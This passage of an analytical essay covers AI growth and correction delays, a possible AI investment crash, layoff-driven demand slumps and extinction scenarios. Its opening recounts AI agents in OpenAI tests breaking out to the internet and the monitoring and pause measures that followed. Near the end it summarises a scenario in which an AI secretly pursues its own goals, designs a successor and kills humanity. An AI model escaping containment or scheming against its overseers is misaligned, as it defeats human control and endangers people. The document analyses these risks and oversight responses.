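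Slow detection explains only part of this delay. OpenAI had a warning more than six weeks before the attack peaked, but the leaders who handled the failure in early July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. An earlier warning would not have helped much if nobody told them what it meant.

Since the attack, OpenAI has expected staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a run could continue while people worked out what was wrong. Half an hour is much shorter than the 13 hours that the agents needed, but it is counted only from when a monitor detects something and pages someone. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved those monitors using what it had learned from this attack, so they may do less well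 against a different one. The company eventually aims to have severe alerts trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

### Where correction can keep up

Automatic limits can act as fast as the machines they control. CME's stopped trading at 2:45:28 without waiting for a human decision. For an even faster remedy, Johnson and colleagues suggest adding programs that trade against the most popular strategies when a jump is about to happen. In their model, this cuts the size of jumps about tenfold, but they did not test it in a real market.

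An automatic limit responds only to what its designers chose to measure. A 0.8% jump within a second is far too small to trigger a brake set at 10%, and OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on the tests that led to the attack. Designers must also choose the limit before they know what the next failure will look like.

Data centres are slow to build, which limits AI's growth rate g, and easy to see, which gives early warning and so shortens the correction delay τ. Both effects reduce g × τ, but they do little about growth that comes from better software on existing chips.

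AI could also speed up the correction itself. Chan and colleagues expect that in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up both threats and defences. Suppose AI makes a threat grow ten times as fast, so that its doubling time falls from four months to 12 days. If AI also cuts a two-year response to 2.4 months, the threat still grows 64-fold during the response, so the defenders are no worse off than before.

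The result changes if AI can't shorten part of the response. If six months of the two years go to manufacturing or public consultation, and AI speeds up only the rest, the response takes 7.8 months. That is long enough for more than 19 doublings, or growth of over 700,000-fold. Some other limit would probably stop the growth before the correction took effect.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this problem with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that infections double every four weeks, and a vaccine takes eight weeks to design and another 20 to make and distribute. Infections grow 128-fold before the vaccine arrives. If AI makes the design instantaneous, they grow only 32-fold. But if an attacker has also used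 AI to design a virus whose infections double every two weeks, they grow 1,024-fold in the same 20 weeks.

The contrast between cyber defence and public health isn't perfect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that slow organisations can hold back cyber defence too. A company may receive a software fix within hours and still take weeks to approve and install it. In the Hugging Face case, agents found a new route to the internet within about a day of OpenAI resuming its tests. In public health, isolating patients slows the spread before a vaccine is ready. People can also do some of the slow work before an outbreak by building factories and stockpiling medical supplies.

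### Pauses and limits on pace

A pause stops growth temporarily while work on the correction continues, and a limit on pace slows growth. The table compares their effects with a four-month doubling time and a two-year response, assuming growth returns to its normal pace after a pause.

| Measure | Growth before the correction takes effect |
|---|---|
| None | 64-fold |
| Six-month pause | 23-fold |
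| One-year pause | 8-fold |
| Growth at half the pace | 8-fold |
| Response in one year | 8-fold |
| Half the pace and response in one year | 2.8-fold |

Halving the pace of AI progress helps as much as halving the response delay. A one-year pause helps equally in this case, but it removes only one year's growth, whereas the other two measures would help again with the next problem.

The assumption about what happens after a pause is optimistic. Researchers keep having ideas during a pause in training, and new chips keep arriving. If developers use both to catch up afterwards, the pause may gain little time. It also gains nothing if the people working on the correction stop too. CME's pause worked because traders and their programs could use the five seconds to reassess the market.

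After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. This was a sensible use of a pause, though OpenAI reports significant costs and delays as a result. But the pause came after the damage was done and applied to only one company. Competitors could keep training, and they may take customers from any company that pauses alone.

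A compulsory pause across the industry would avoid that problem, but governments would need time to agree on one. If that took a year, AI capability would grow 8-fold before the pause began. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that policymakers should prepare such measures in advance and activate them when evidence of danger appears. They propose limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, ways to verify that companies and countries comply, and arrangements with data-centre operators to pause particular AI research. They also suggest emergency plans and the careful use of AI within government, which would shorten the response.

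A ready-made power to pause carries risks too. A false alarm could delay medical benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. Mistakenly halting AI research for a year could do far more harm than mistakenly stopping trading on an exchange for five seconds, so a government needs stronger evidence before it acts, and gathering that evidence delays the response further. Short pauses with low triggers reduce this problem, because people can extend them if the danger turns out to be real.

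Preventing overshoot only by slowing growth would require severe limits. In the delayed logistic equation, if the response lags by two years, growth avoids overshoot only when the doubling time is at least 45 months, about eleven times the present four months. Companies and governments are unlikely to accept such a slowdown. If the response lagged by two months, the present doubling time would be just long enough to avoid overshoot.

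## How the AI investment boom could end in a crash

Investment can overshoot for the same reason a population does in the delayed logistic equation. A company orders a data centre one to three years before the site earns anything, so it has to guess future demand. By the time revenue shows whether the guess was right, the company and its competitors have ordered more sites. If they all guessed too high, spending can fall sharply.

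### From expected profits to forced cuts

In 1978 the economist Charles Kindleberger, drawing on Hyman Minsky's theories, described a pattern in centuries of financial crises. As Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* explains, a boom often starts with a new technology that gives investors good reason for optimism. They become too optimistic and borrow to make bigger bets. When profits disappoint, the assets they bought lose value, but their debts stay the same size. Borrowers then struggle to repay, lenders lose money, and a fall in the market can turn into a recession. This can happen even if the technology proves as important as investors hoped.

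Minsky grouped borrowers by how they plan to repay. Cautious borrowers can cover both interest and principal out of income. Others can pay only the interest, and need a new loan when the old one falls due. The most exposed can't even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling an asset at a profit. Long booms encourage risky borrowing because lenders are happy to refinance while prices are rising.

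The AI boom matches the early stages of this pattern. Investors expect very large profits, partly because they expect AI to speed up its own development. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, called this a "key part of the investment thesis", according to Emirates 24/7's *The $30 trillion AI question*. Spending has also far exceeded revenue. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it.

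At first the largest companies could pay for much of their AI investment out of their other profits. But in July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow (the cash left after investment) since it listed in 2004. Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies* puts the direct debt of six large AI spenders at $460 billion and their lease commitments at another $1.2 trillion. By October, companies had borrowed nearly half a trillion dollars for AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk*.

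Debt magnifies losses. If a developer builds a $100 million data centre with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, a 10% fall in the site's value halves the developer's stake, and a 20% fall wipes it out.

Some suppliers also finance their customers. In July Nvidia was in talks to guarantee up to $250 billion of computing leases for OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. Such arrangements raise everyone's revenue during a boom, but they also spread one company's losses to others. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) point out in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that if OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers to cheaper open models, cloud companies would rent out less computing power and their shares in the two firms would lose value.

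A small disappointment can start a crash in AI investment, because chip orders depend on how fast demand for computing is growing. Suppose cloud companies own 100 million chips and replace a fifth of them each year. To expand by 50%, they buy 70 million. The next year they own 150 million and want to expand by only 20%, so they buy 30 million for growth and 30 million as replacements. Demand is still growing by 20%, but chip orders have fallen by 14%. If demand had stopped growing altogether, orders would have fallen by 57%.

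A fall in share prices can then cause further falls. Lower share prices and nervous lenders make it harder to raise money, so companies postpone data centres. Their suppliers earn less, and their shares fall too. Firms with debts to refinance may have to cut spending even if they still believe in the technology.

### How much AI has to earn

Suppose companies invest $725 billion a year. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* reports that the consultancy Bain expects five large cloud companies to invest slightly more, $780 billion, in 2026, though not all of it for AI. Suppose also that the equipment lasts five years, investors want a 10% annual return, and half of revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, leaving a 50% margin to pay for the equipment.

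The formula for a fixed-rate loan gives the amount that must be left over each year:

$725 billion × 0.10/(1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $191 billion

At a 50% margin, revenue has to be twice that, or about $380 billion a year for five years, to pay for just one year's spending. The next year's $725 billion requires another $380 billion a year, and once five years of spending overlap, the companies need about $1.9 trillion a year. The total then levels off, because old equipment retires as fast as new equipment arrives. All of this has to be revenue the companies would not have earned without the investment.

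The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue for each year's spending | Yearly revenue once spending overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | $380 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Investors accept no return | $290 billion | $1.45 trillion |
| Margin of 70% | $270 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Margin of 30% | $640 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $580 billion | $1.75 trillion |
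| Revenue starts a year late | $500 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| Spending of $1.14 trillion a year | $600 billion | $3.0 trillion |

The margin matters most, so a price war is especially dangerous. Persuasion, an online magazine, reports that AI developers began offering discounts of up to 75% in the summer of 2026. If equipment lasts three years instead of five, the total seems to change little, but the same spending keeps only three years' worth of chips running, so each chip has to earn about 50% more.

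The last row uses Bernstein and Cummings' figure for planned spending, $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. The result matches the independent estimates they collected, in which AI needs to bring in an extra $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030. Marin Ivezic, founder of Applied Quantum, uses a simpler rule of about 50 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar invested, according to TechRadar's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, and the calculation above gives 53 cents. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that the US AI sector alone needs $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 to earn 10%.

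Bain arrives at a much higher figure of $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031. It expects investment to reach $1.5 trillion a year and notes that cloud companies usually invest about a quarter of their revenue. But a business could earn less revenue for each dollar it invests and still make its investors a 10% return. Under the assumptions used here, investing $1.5 trillion a year would require about $4 trillion in annual revenue.

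Bernstein said in a discussion on 12 November that the industry needed $2–3 trillion and earned just under $300 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. The two numbers may not be comparable, because Bernstein and Cummings' $277 billion is a total since 2024. Their other figures imply that the six companies earned about $180 billion from AI in the latest year, which would have to roughly double every year to reach $2.4–3.0 trillion in 2030. But Bernstein and Cummings also say that, on the most generous assumptions, the companies need only five to six times what they make now, which would take growth of 50–57% a year.

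### Whether revenue can catch up

The leading AI companies have recently more than doubled each year. If they kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate the AI Futures Project used, they would pass $2.4 trillion in spring 2029.

Existing uses of AI might pay for a good part of the investment. Bain estimates that by 2031 they could bring in $200–400 billion a year from consumers and $1–1.4 trillion from businesses. The total of $1.2–1.8 trillion is nearly enough to support spending of $725 billion a year, but far short of what $1.5 trillion a year would need. Bain expects the rest to come from robotics, drug discovery and other markets that hardly exist yet.

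Nicholas Mersch, an analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), argues that this boom differs from the dot-com boom because customers are using the capacity that companies build. The difference matters because in the 1990s telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. But heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit if developers sell below cost. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that in 2025 OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic lost $1.76, compared with less than 80 cents for Uber in 2016.

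Customers are also trying to control their AI spending. Persuasion reports that Uber and Walmart have limited how much AI their staff can use or switched to cheaper open models. Businesses usually take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. In 1900 electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in American factories, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%. AI chips bought today will wear out or become obsolete long before a 30-year adoption period ends.

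Bernstein and Cummings accept that someone will eventually make trillions from AI, but they doubt that the money will come soon enough for the people paying for the data centres. Their argument seems to be the strongest case for a crash, because it doesn't require AI progress to stall.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The main US share indices reached record highs on 6 October. Two days later chip shares fell 3.4% after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had signalled. The same week Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, withdrew a $5 billion initial public offering (IPO, a first sale of shares to the public). The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps US$5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand* gives reasons specific to Firmus, which had only two data centres, both leased, and wanted nearly three times its August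 valuation.

By 20 November the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. The seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that on 25 November the main index of chip shares was more than 43% below its June record.

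Investors were still willing to fund AI companies. On 19 November Anthropic raised $91 billion in its IPO. Its shares, sold at $83, briefly rose to $115, fell below $74 within a week and were back above $110 by 1 December.

Lenders became nervous earlier than shareholders. The clearest sign is the price of a credit default swap, which insures a lender against a company's failure to repay. If insurers expect lenders to recover 40% of their money after a default, a rough formula for the chance of default within five years is

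1 − e^(−5 × yearly premium/0.6)

The premiums in the table come from Protos and from *KI-Schulden* (2026), an article on a German investment site. CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them.

| Company | Yearly premium, July | Yearly premium, late November | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 8.6% | 13.1% | 67% |
| Oracle | 2.2% | 3.6% | 26% |
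| Alphabet | 0.7% | 0.9% | 8% |

These figures aren't forecasts, because insurers usually charge more than the expected loss in return for taking the risk. *KI-Schulden* also warns that a few trades can move prices in such a thin market. The differences between companies are more informative. Lenders see a serious risk at firms that depend on borrowed money and little at Alphabet, which has a profitable advertising business.

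A fall in confidence can also raise borrowing costs, as CoreWeave's case shows. The company had $46.9 billion of debt and paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, a rate of about 7% a year. By 25 November the yield on some of its bonds was almost 18%. It has to repay $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. Refinancing that amount at 18% instead of 7% would add roughly $700 million a year to its interest bill.

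Share prices had partly recovered by early December. On 2 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,401, about 5% below its record. The day before, it traded at 17 times expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times. That price looks modest if companies achieve those earnings, but the building boom itself inflates profits. When a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips, the chipmaker records the whole sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over five or six years. Their combined profits therefore rise at first, even if the chips never earn back what they cost.

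The recovery is weak evidence that the danger has passed. The biggest rise came on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares rose 31.5%, adding nearly $1 trillion in value, according to Head Topics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*. His return was not evidence that data centres would earn back their cost. In The National Memo, the economist Paul Krugman recalls that the dot-com crash included huge temporary rallies, which many people attributed to interest-rate cuts. This time rates are going up, and on 2 December traders expected the US central bank to raise them the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

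None of this amounts to an investment crash yet, because capital expenditure has not fallen. In late October the large cloud companies were still raising their spending plans, though some had become more careful. Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns* reports that Oracle announced it would raise only $20 billion more over the next several years, and that the cost of insuring its debt fell by the most in nearly nine months. When lenders reward restraint in this way, a boom can cool without crashing.

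### What economists expect

The consultancy Capital Economics gives the most specific timing. Its "best guess" is that the AI bubble will begin to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 will fall by at least 20%, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026). In the same article, Kenneth French of Dartmouth College says nobody has enough information to judge whether prices are too high or too low. Bernstein considers a bubble probable. Jason Furman, who like Bernstein once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, won't rule one out, but recalls that he called the carmaker Tesla a bubble in 2017.

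Economists disagree more sharply about the damage. Krugman leaves open whether AI is a bubble, but says that if it burst, a recession would "almost surely" follow, probably worse than the one after the dot-com boom, with unemployment staying high for several years. He also predicts that if the bust comes within two years, the White House and Congress will fail to agree on a rescue. Furman observes that falls in share prices alone have rarely caused recessions.

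How much a crash would hurt the US economy depends partly on how much of the boom takes place there. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that without data centres the country would "basically be in a recession right now", Columbia Business School reports. But Furman estimates that the boom adds only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to US growth, and that about 75% of data-centre investment is spent on imports. If so, much of the production lost in a crash would be in Taiwan and South Korea.

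Goldman Sachs expects $581 billion of AI investment in the US in 2026. If companies cut that in half and three quarters of the cut fell on imports, the direct loss to US production would be about $73 billion, or roughly 0.2% of output. Falling share prices could do more harm. If American households had borne the whole $4 trillion stock market loss of October and November and spent three cents less for each dollar they lost, their spending would have fallen by $120 billion. Furman, Krugman and Bernstein agree that a crash would hurt the economy mainly by reducing household wealth and therefore spending.

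The two effects together would probably cause a mild recession at most, so a severe one would require losses to spread through the financial system. Most of the big borrowers are profitable, which makes that less likely, but outsiders can't easily see who would bear the losses on leases, guarantees and private loans. The damage might not show immediately. Persuasion notes that the US housing bubble burst in the summer of 2007, more than a year before the worst of the financial crisis.

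The investor Ruchir Sharma expects the damage to be "severe but not permanent" and AI to keep advancing after the speculation ends, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026). Past technology booms mostly support his view that progress will continue.

### Railways, dot-coms and AI winters

American railway companies borrowed heavily to lay track, and in 1873 their failures set off a financial panic and a long depression. Trains kept running, and later owners used the track for decades. During the dot-com boom, Global Crossing and other companies laid fibre-optic cables. Global Crossing went bankrupt, but the internet still needed the cables. The recession after the dot-com crash was fairly mild, which Planet Money attributes partly to the smaller role of debt.

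*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues, examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They found bubbles in the share prices of the companies that brought the innovations to market in 73% of cases, and the bubbles were larger for more radical innovations. On average, shareholders who held on from the start of a bubble to its end still did better than the market.

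Most of the innovations in the study's sample were real but overpriced for a time, which weakens the common argument that AI can't be a bubble because the technology is real. But the 73% figure is not the probability that AI investment will crash. The sample consists of innovations that people later recognised as major, and a bubble in a few companies' shares doesn't necessarily bring down investment across an industry.

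AI has also had slumps, known as AI winters. In the 1970s governments lost patience with researchers who had promised too much. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led to deep funding cuts in Britain, and US military funding also shrank. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on specialised computers, whose market collapsed in 1987 when cheaper ordinary machines could do the same work. The expert systems were also expensive to update, and funding fell again.

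Both AI winters began because the technology fell short, but a crash today could begin even if the technology works, if it earns too little. The older systems also had few users and so brought in little revenue to fund development, but research continued. The method for training neural networks that underlies today's AI became widely known in 1986, just before the second winter, and researchers kept improving it on a small scale.

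During earlier AI winters, the field still benefited from faster computers, because demand from offices, homes and video games paid for better chips. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so a crash could slow improvements in computing.

### What a crash would do to AI progress

Existing models would survive a crash, as would researchers' knowledge of how to build them. Data centres would mostly keep running, perhaps under new owners who had bought them cheaply. But computing power would grow more slowly.

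*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an AI system's time horizon as dependent on training computation and better algorithms, and assumes that developers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In this model, if the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, and a doubling time of four months would become eight.

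A cut in spending would slow growth gradually. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and increases it 2.2-fold each year, the rate at which the value of OpenAI's hardware grew. It would add 120 units in the next year. If a crash cuts purchases to 60 units a year and no chips wear out, its computing power would rise to 160, 220 and then 280 units over three years, whereas without the crash it would have passed 1,000. In the model, a 12-hour time horizon would grow over those three years to about 180 hours, roughly a working month, instead of the three or so working years it would reach at the present pace.

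The company would still make progress. This calculation treats every cut in chip purchases as a cut in research, but a lab short of money might also move chips from experiments to paying customers, which would slow research further. However, falling rental prices for computing power would help any lab that still had cash.

Even if companies stopped buying chips entirely, the stock would take time to shrink. If purchases had been growing 2.2-fold a year and chips last five years, more than half the chips would be less than a year old when purchases stopped. About 80% would still be running three years later, but none would be two years after that. Later companies would have much less time to find uses for AI chips than earlier ones had for railways and cables, which lasted for decades after their owners failed.

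The model also assumes that algorithms can't keep improving faster and faster on a fixed amount of computing power. The dispute over experiments and the returns to research effort is about whether they can. If Chan and colleagues' central estimates are right, and AI has already automated AI research when the crash comes, software progress could accelerate without new chips. An earlier crash could delay that automation by years, so the timing of a crash may matter more to AI progress than its size.

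### Recessions and automation

A crash that slowed the development of AI could still speed up its use. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. Planet Money reports that 88% of the decline in these jobs' share of employment between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or in the months just before and after them. The three US recessions in that period made up only about a tenth of it, not counting the months around them.

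One explanation is that firms put off unpopular changes while business is good. In a recession they lay people off anyway, and when sales recover they buy machines instead of rehiring. Gita Gopinath, a former senior IMF official, says that firms did this after the 2008 financial crisis and fears larger job losses from AI, according to New India Abroad's *Gita Gopinath warns AI could deepen job losses*. Furman shares this fear about AI-related layoffs and said that the prospect "terrifies" him.

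The timing doesn't prove that recessions cause automation, because factories and building sites employ many people in routine jobs and cut staff in recessions whether or not new machines are available. Firms also have less money to spend on new systems in a downturn. But AI may need less upfront spending than earlier machines, because a firm can rent it by the month, and a price war among AI companies would make it cheaper still. In a crash, those price cuts could cause heavy losses for shareholders while making it easier for other firms to replace workers with AI.

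## How successful AI could still end in economic or human collapse

An investment crash requires AI to earn less than investors hoped. Two other forecasts of collapse, one from a slump in demand and one from a loss of human control, assume that AI works.

### A spiral of layoffs and falling demand

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an essay better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but software and financial shares fell the week it was published, according to Claims Journal (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

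The story runs as follows.

1. AI agents become good enough to replace many programmers, advisers and middle managers. Firms lay them off, profits rise, and US share prices peak in October 2026.
2. The displaced workers spend less. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Because the top tenth of earners do more than half of US consumer spending, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%.
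3. Firms with weaker sales automate further. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its costs fall by $15 million while its AI suppliers earn four times as much, so AI keeps improving during the recession.
4. Software companies that charge per user lose income as their customers cut staff. They default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, and the losses reach life insurers.
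5. Well-paid homeowners start to fall behind on their mortgages.

In the essay's scenario, by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak, and labour's share of US output has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Mortgages have not yet failed on a large scale. If they did, the fall in share prices would probably approach the 57% of the 2008 financial crisis.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might destroy the demand they all depend on. Suppose AI does a job for 30% of the wage, so a firm saves 70 cents per dollar of wages it cuts. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. The industry's sales then fall by 35 cents for each dollar of wages cut. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses only 3.5 cents of those sales, and its rivals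 lose the rest.

Each further task is harder to automate than the last. A single firm keeps automating until the added difficulty costs 66.5 cents per dollar of wages, but the ten firms' combined profits would be highest if they each stopped at 35 cents. They therefore automate nearly twice as much as is best for them together, even if they all foresee the result. In the model, a tax on automation equal to the 31.5 cents that rivals lose would correct this, but a universal basic income would not, because it leaves each firm's incentive to automate unchanged.

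The model explains excessive automation but not a spiral. In its basic version, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on how much its rivals automate, so falling sales don't lead it to automate more. The third step of the Citrini story requires falling sales to have that effect.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which weak sales reduce profits and lower profits push firms to automate faster, while new kinds of work partly make up for the lost jobs. Chen concludes that labour's share of income settles at a lower level if AI improves slowly, but falls to zero if AI improves faster than some threshold. The proof in the main text doesn't establish this threshold, because faster displacement makes labour's share more stable in its stability equation, which is the opposite of the claim. A self-reinforcing spiral remains possible, but neither model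 demonstrates one.

### What could replace the lost wages

Citrini Research describes the loop as having "no natural brake", but economists who replied to the essay named several. A rough calculation shows how strong those brakes would have to be. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 40 cents. If ten percentage points of output move from wages to profits, as in the scenario, consumption falls by 5% of output. Other spending would have to rise by the same amount to keep total demand from falling.

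Lower prices could fill part of it. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asks where AI's revenue would come from if nobody could afford the products. If machines produce far more goods, sellers have to cut prices until people buy them. This is a good reply to the idea that output could keep booming without customers, but it works less well for people in debt. A household might earn $100,000 and pay $30,000 of it on a mortgage. If its pay and all prices fall by 10%, the mortgage payment stays the same, and the income left after paying it buys about 5% less than before.

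By Chen's figures, a typical borrower with a good credit record whose income is 50% above the required debt payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting each year. A permanent 20% pay cut raises that chance to 18%, and a 30% cut raises it to 40%. Chen argues that a national mortgage crisis would also require the income losses to last, to hit many borrowers at once, and to leave them unable to renegotiate their loans. House prices in Detroit fell 40% when its car industry declined in the 2000s, but local collapses like this need not spread nationwide.

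Profits can also return to the economy as investment. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, put AI investment at 2% of US output in February 2026. That share would have to rise to 7% for AI investment alone to fill the whole gap. The firm also argues that, under national accounting rules, demand can't fall while output rises, because every dollar of output is also a dollar of someone's spending. That is true, and it undermines the essay's notion of "Ghost GDP", output that keeps growing but never reaches households. But it doesn't rule out a recession, and in the essay output is already shrinking by mid-2027.

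The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in Very Serious, dismissed the argument as "a conjuring trick". Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, give a reason to take it more seriously. In their model, automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. If the central bank doesn't react, spending falls, firms have little reason to invest, and output drops even though the economy could produce more than before. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology causes a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption rises later because output grows enough to more than offset their smaller share of it.

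The central bank could find it hard to keep everyone employed. For that, wages have to fall relative to prices, but employers seldom cut pay in dollars, so inflation has to rise early in the transition. Later, weak consumption may call for interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts, which make workers cheaper to hire and raise their incomes.

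To prevent a slump, policymakers only have to keep total spending up, which doesn't require restoring the jobs lost to AI. This answers Citrini Research's objection that cheap credit can't change the fact that an AI agent does a manager's work for $200 a month. If the government borrowed the money and recipients spent 90% of it, payments worth about 5.6% of output would close the gap. Citrini also notes that the US ran deficits of 15% during the pandemic. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026), the economist Noah Smith also doubts that AI will crash the economy, and thinks governments would know how to respond if it did.

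Deciding who should receive the money is harder than raising it. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan asks how officials would tell a worker replaced by AI from one who lost a job for other reasons. Generous payments to everyone out of work would make it more expensive to hire people for jobs that still need them. Rajan thinks the outcome also depends on competition among AI companies. If a few companies can charge high prices, they and their investors keep most of the gains. But if many similar models compete, AI becomes cheap, and other firms can lower their prices, expand and hire.

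Competition would thus protect demand, but a price war would ruin many AI investors. The Citrini spiral and an investment crash are therefore partly alternatives, although Rajan describes a path to both in which AI companies win monopoly profits, voters demand that the government take those profits away, and the companies can't repay their debts.

The weakest step in the scenario is from lower wages to a long fall in total spending. Changes in prices, investment, owners' spending, and central bank and government policy would together have to offset too little of that fall for about two years. The speed of the layoffs is also doubtful. Rajan notes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last American operator kept her job until the 1980s. Political deadlock over a remedy could still make the scenario much more likely.

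### How the scenario compares with 2026

The essay put the S&P 500's peak near 8,000 in October 2026, and the index reached its record of about 7,800 on 6 October. But investors sold for reasons other than those in the essay, including tighter credit and doubts about AI spending. In the essay, interest rates fall after the peak because bond investors expect consumers to spend less, whereas in early December 2026 traders expected a rate rise. This is only weak evidence against a slump in demand, because Fornaro and Wolf's model also has higher inflation early on.

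Evidence from the labour market is also thin. investingLive's *I don't see mass unemployment or displacement from AI* (2026) reports that Mary Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, saw no sign of mass displacement in May. Chen found that wages rose more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023, but the same was true between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The difference between the two periods was not statistically significant.

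These data could miss the beginning of a spiral. Chen expects firms to stop hiring before they lay people off, and a job that nobody advertises doesn't appear in the unemployment figures. In July, economists issued a joint statement warning of possible large-scale displacement, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a demand for better information from people who admit they can't see clearly. Fast-growing output per hour, falling consumer spending and rising mortgage arrears among high earners would together be much stronger evidence than layoffs alone.

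A milder outcome than collapse may be more likely. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts a comparison with the "Engels' pause", a period during Britain's Industrial Revolution when output per person grew but wages stagnated for decades. The economy didn't collapse, so the comparison supports fears about pay and inequality more than a forecast of a crash.

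### Extinction on a chart of living standards

Human extinction would be permanent, unlike a slump in demand, which governments can reverse. An unusual 2025 chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas includes both extinction and fast growth among the possible futures. The chart, in Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, starts with US output per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9% a year through two world wars and the Great Depression. It then shows several paths to 2050.

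In the ordinary scenario, AI is the latest technology to keep growth at 1.9%. In a slightly better one, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which makes people about 3% richer, or a few thousand dollars each in 2050. In the benign scenario, machines improve ever faster until they can produce everything and scarcity ends. In the last scenario, machines overtake people, turn malevolent and drive humanity extinct.

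Wynne and Derr drew the two extreme paths as hypothetical illustrations and saw little evidence for either. The chart therefore shows that a central bank's economists thought extinction worth including, but it doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. Output per person is also a strange measure of catastrophe, because it would rise if half of humanity died and the machines kept working.

AI could kill people without being malevolent. In the best-known ending of *AI 2027*, staff at the leading AI company find signs that their best system is working against them, but they keep using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The system designs its successor to serve its own goals. The successor gives good advice, wins officials' trust and directs a fast-growing robot economy. By mid-2030, according to the Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction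 of humanity*, the AIs kill everyone to make room for more solar panels and data centres. In the scenario's other ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

In the fatal ending, people lose control well before anyone dies, and output booms in the meantime.

### Growth that looks ordinary until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. In a 2021 written debate with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, he argued that AI might add little to world output before it kills everyone.

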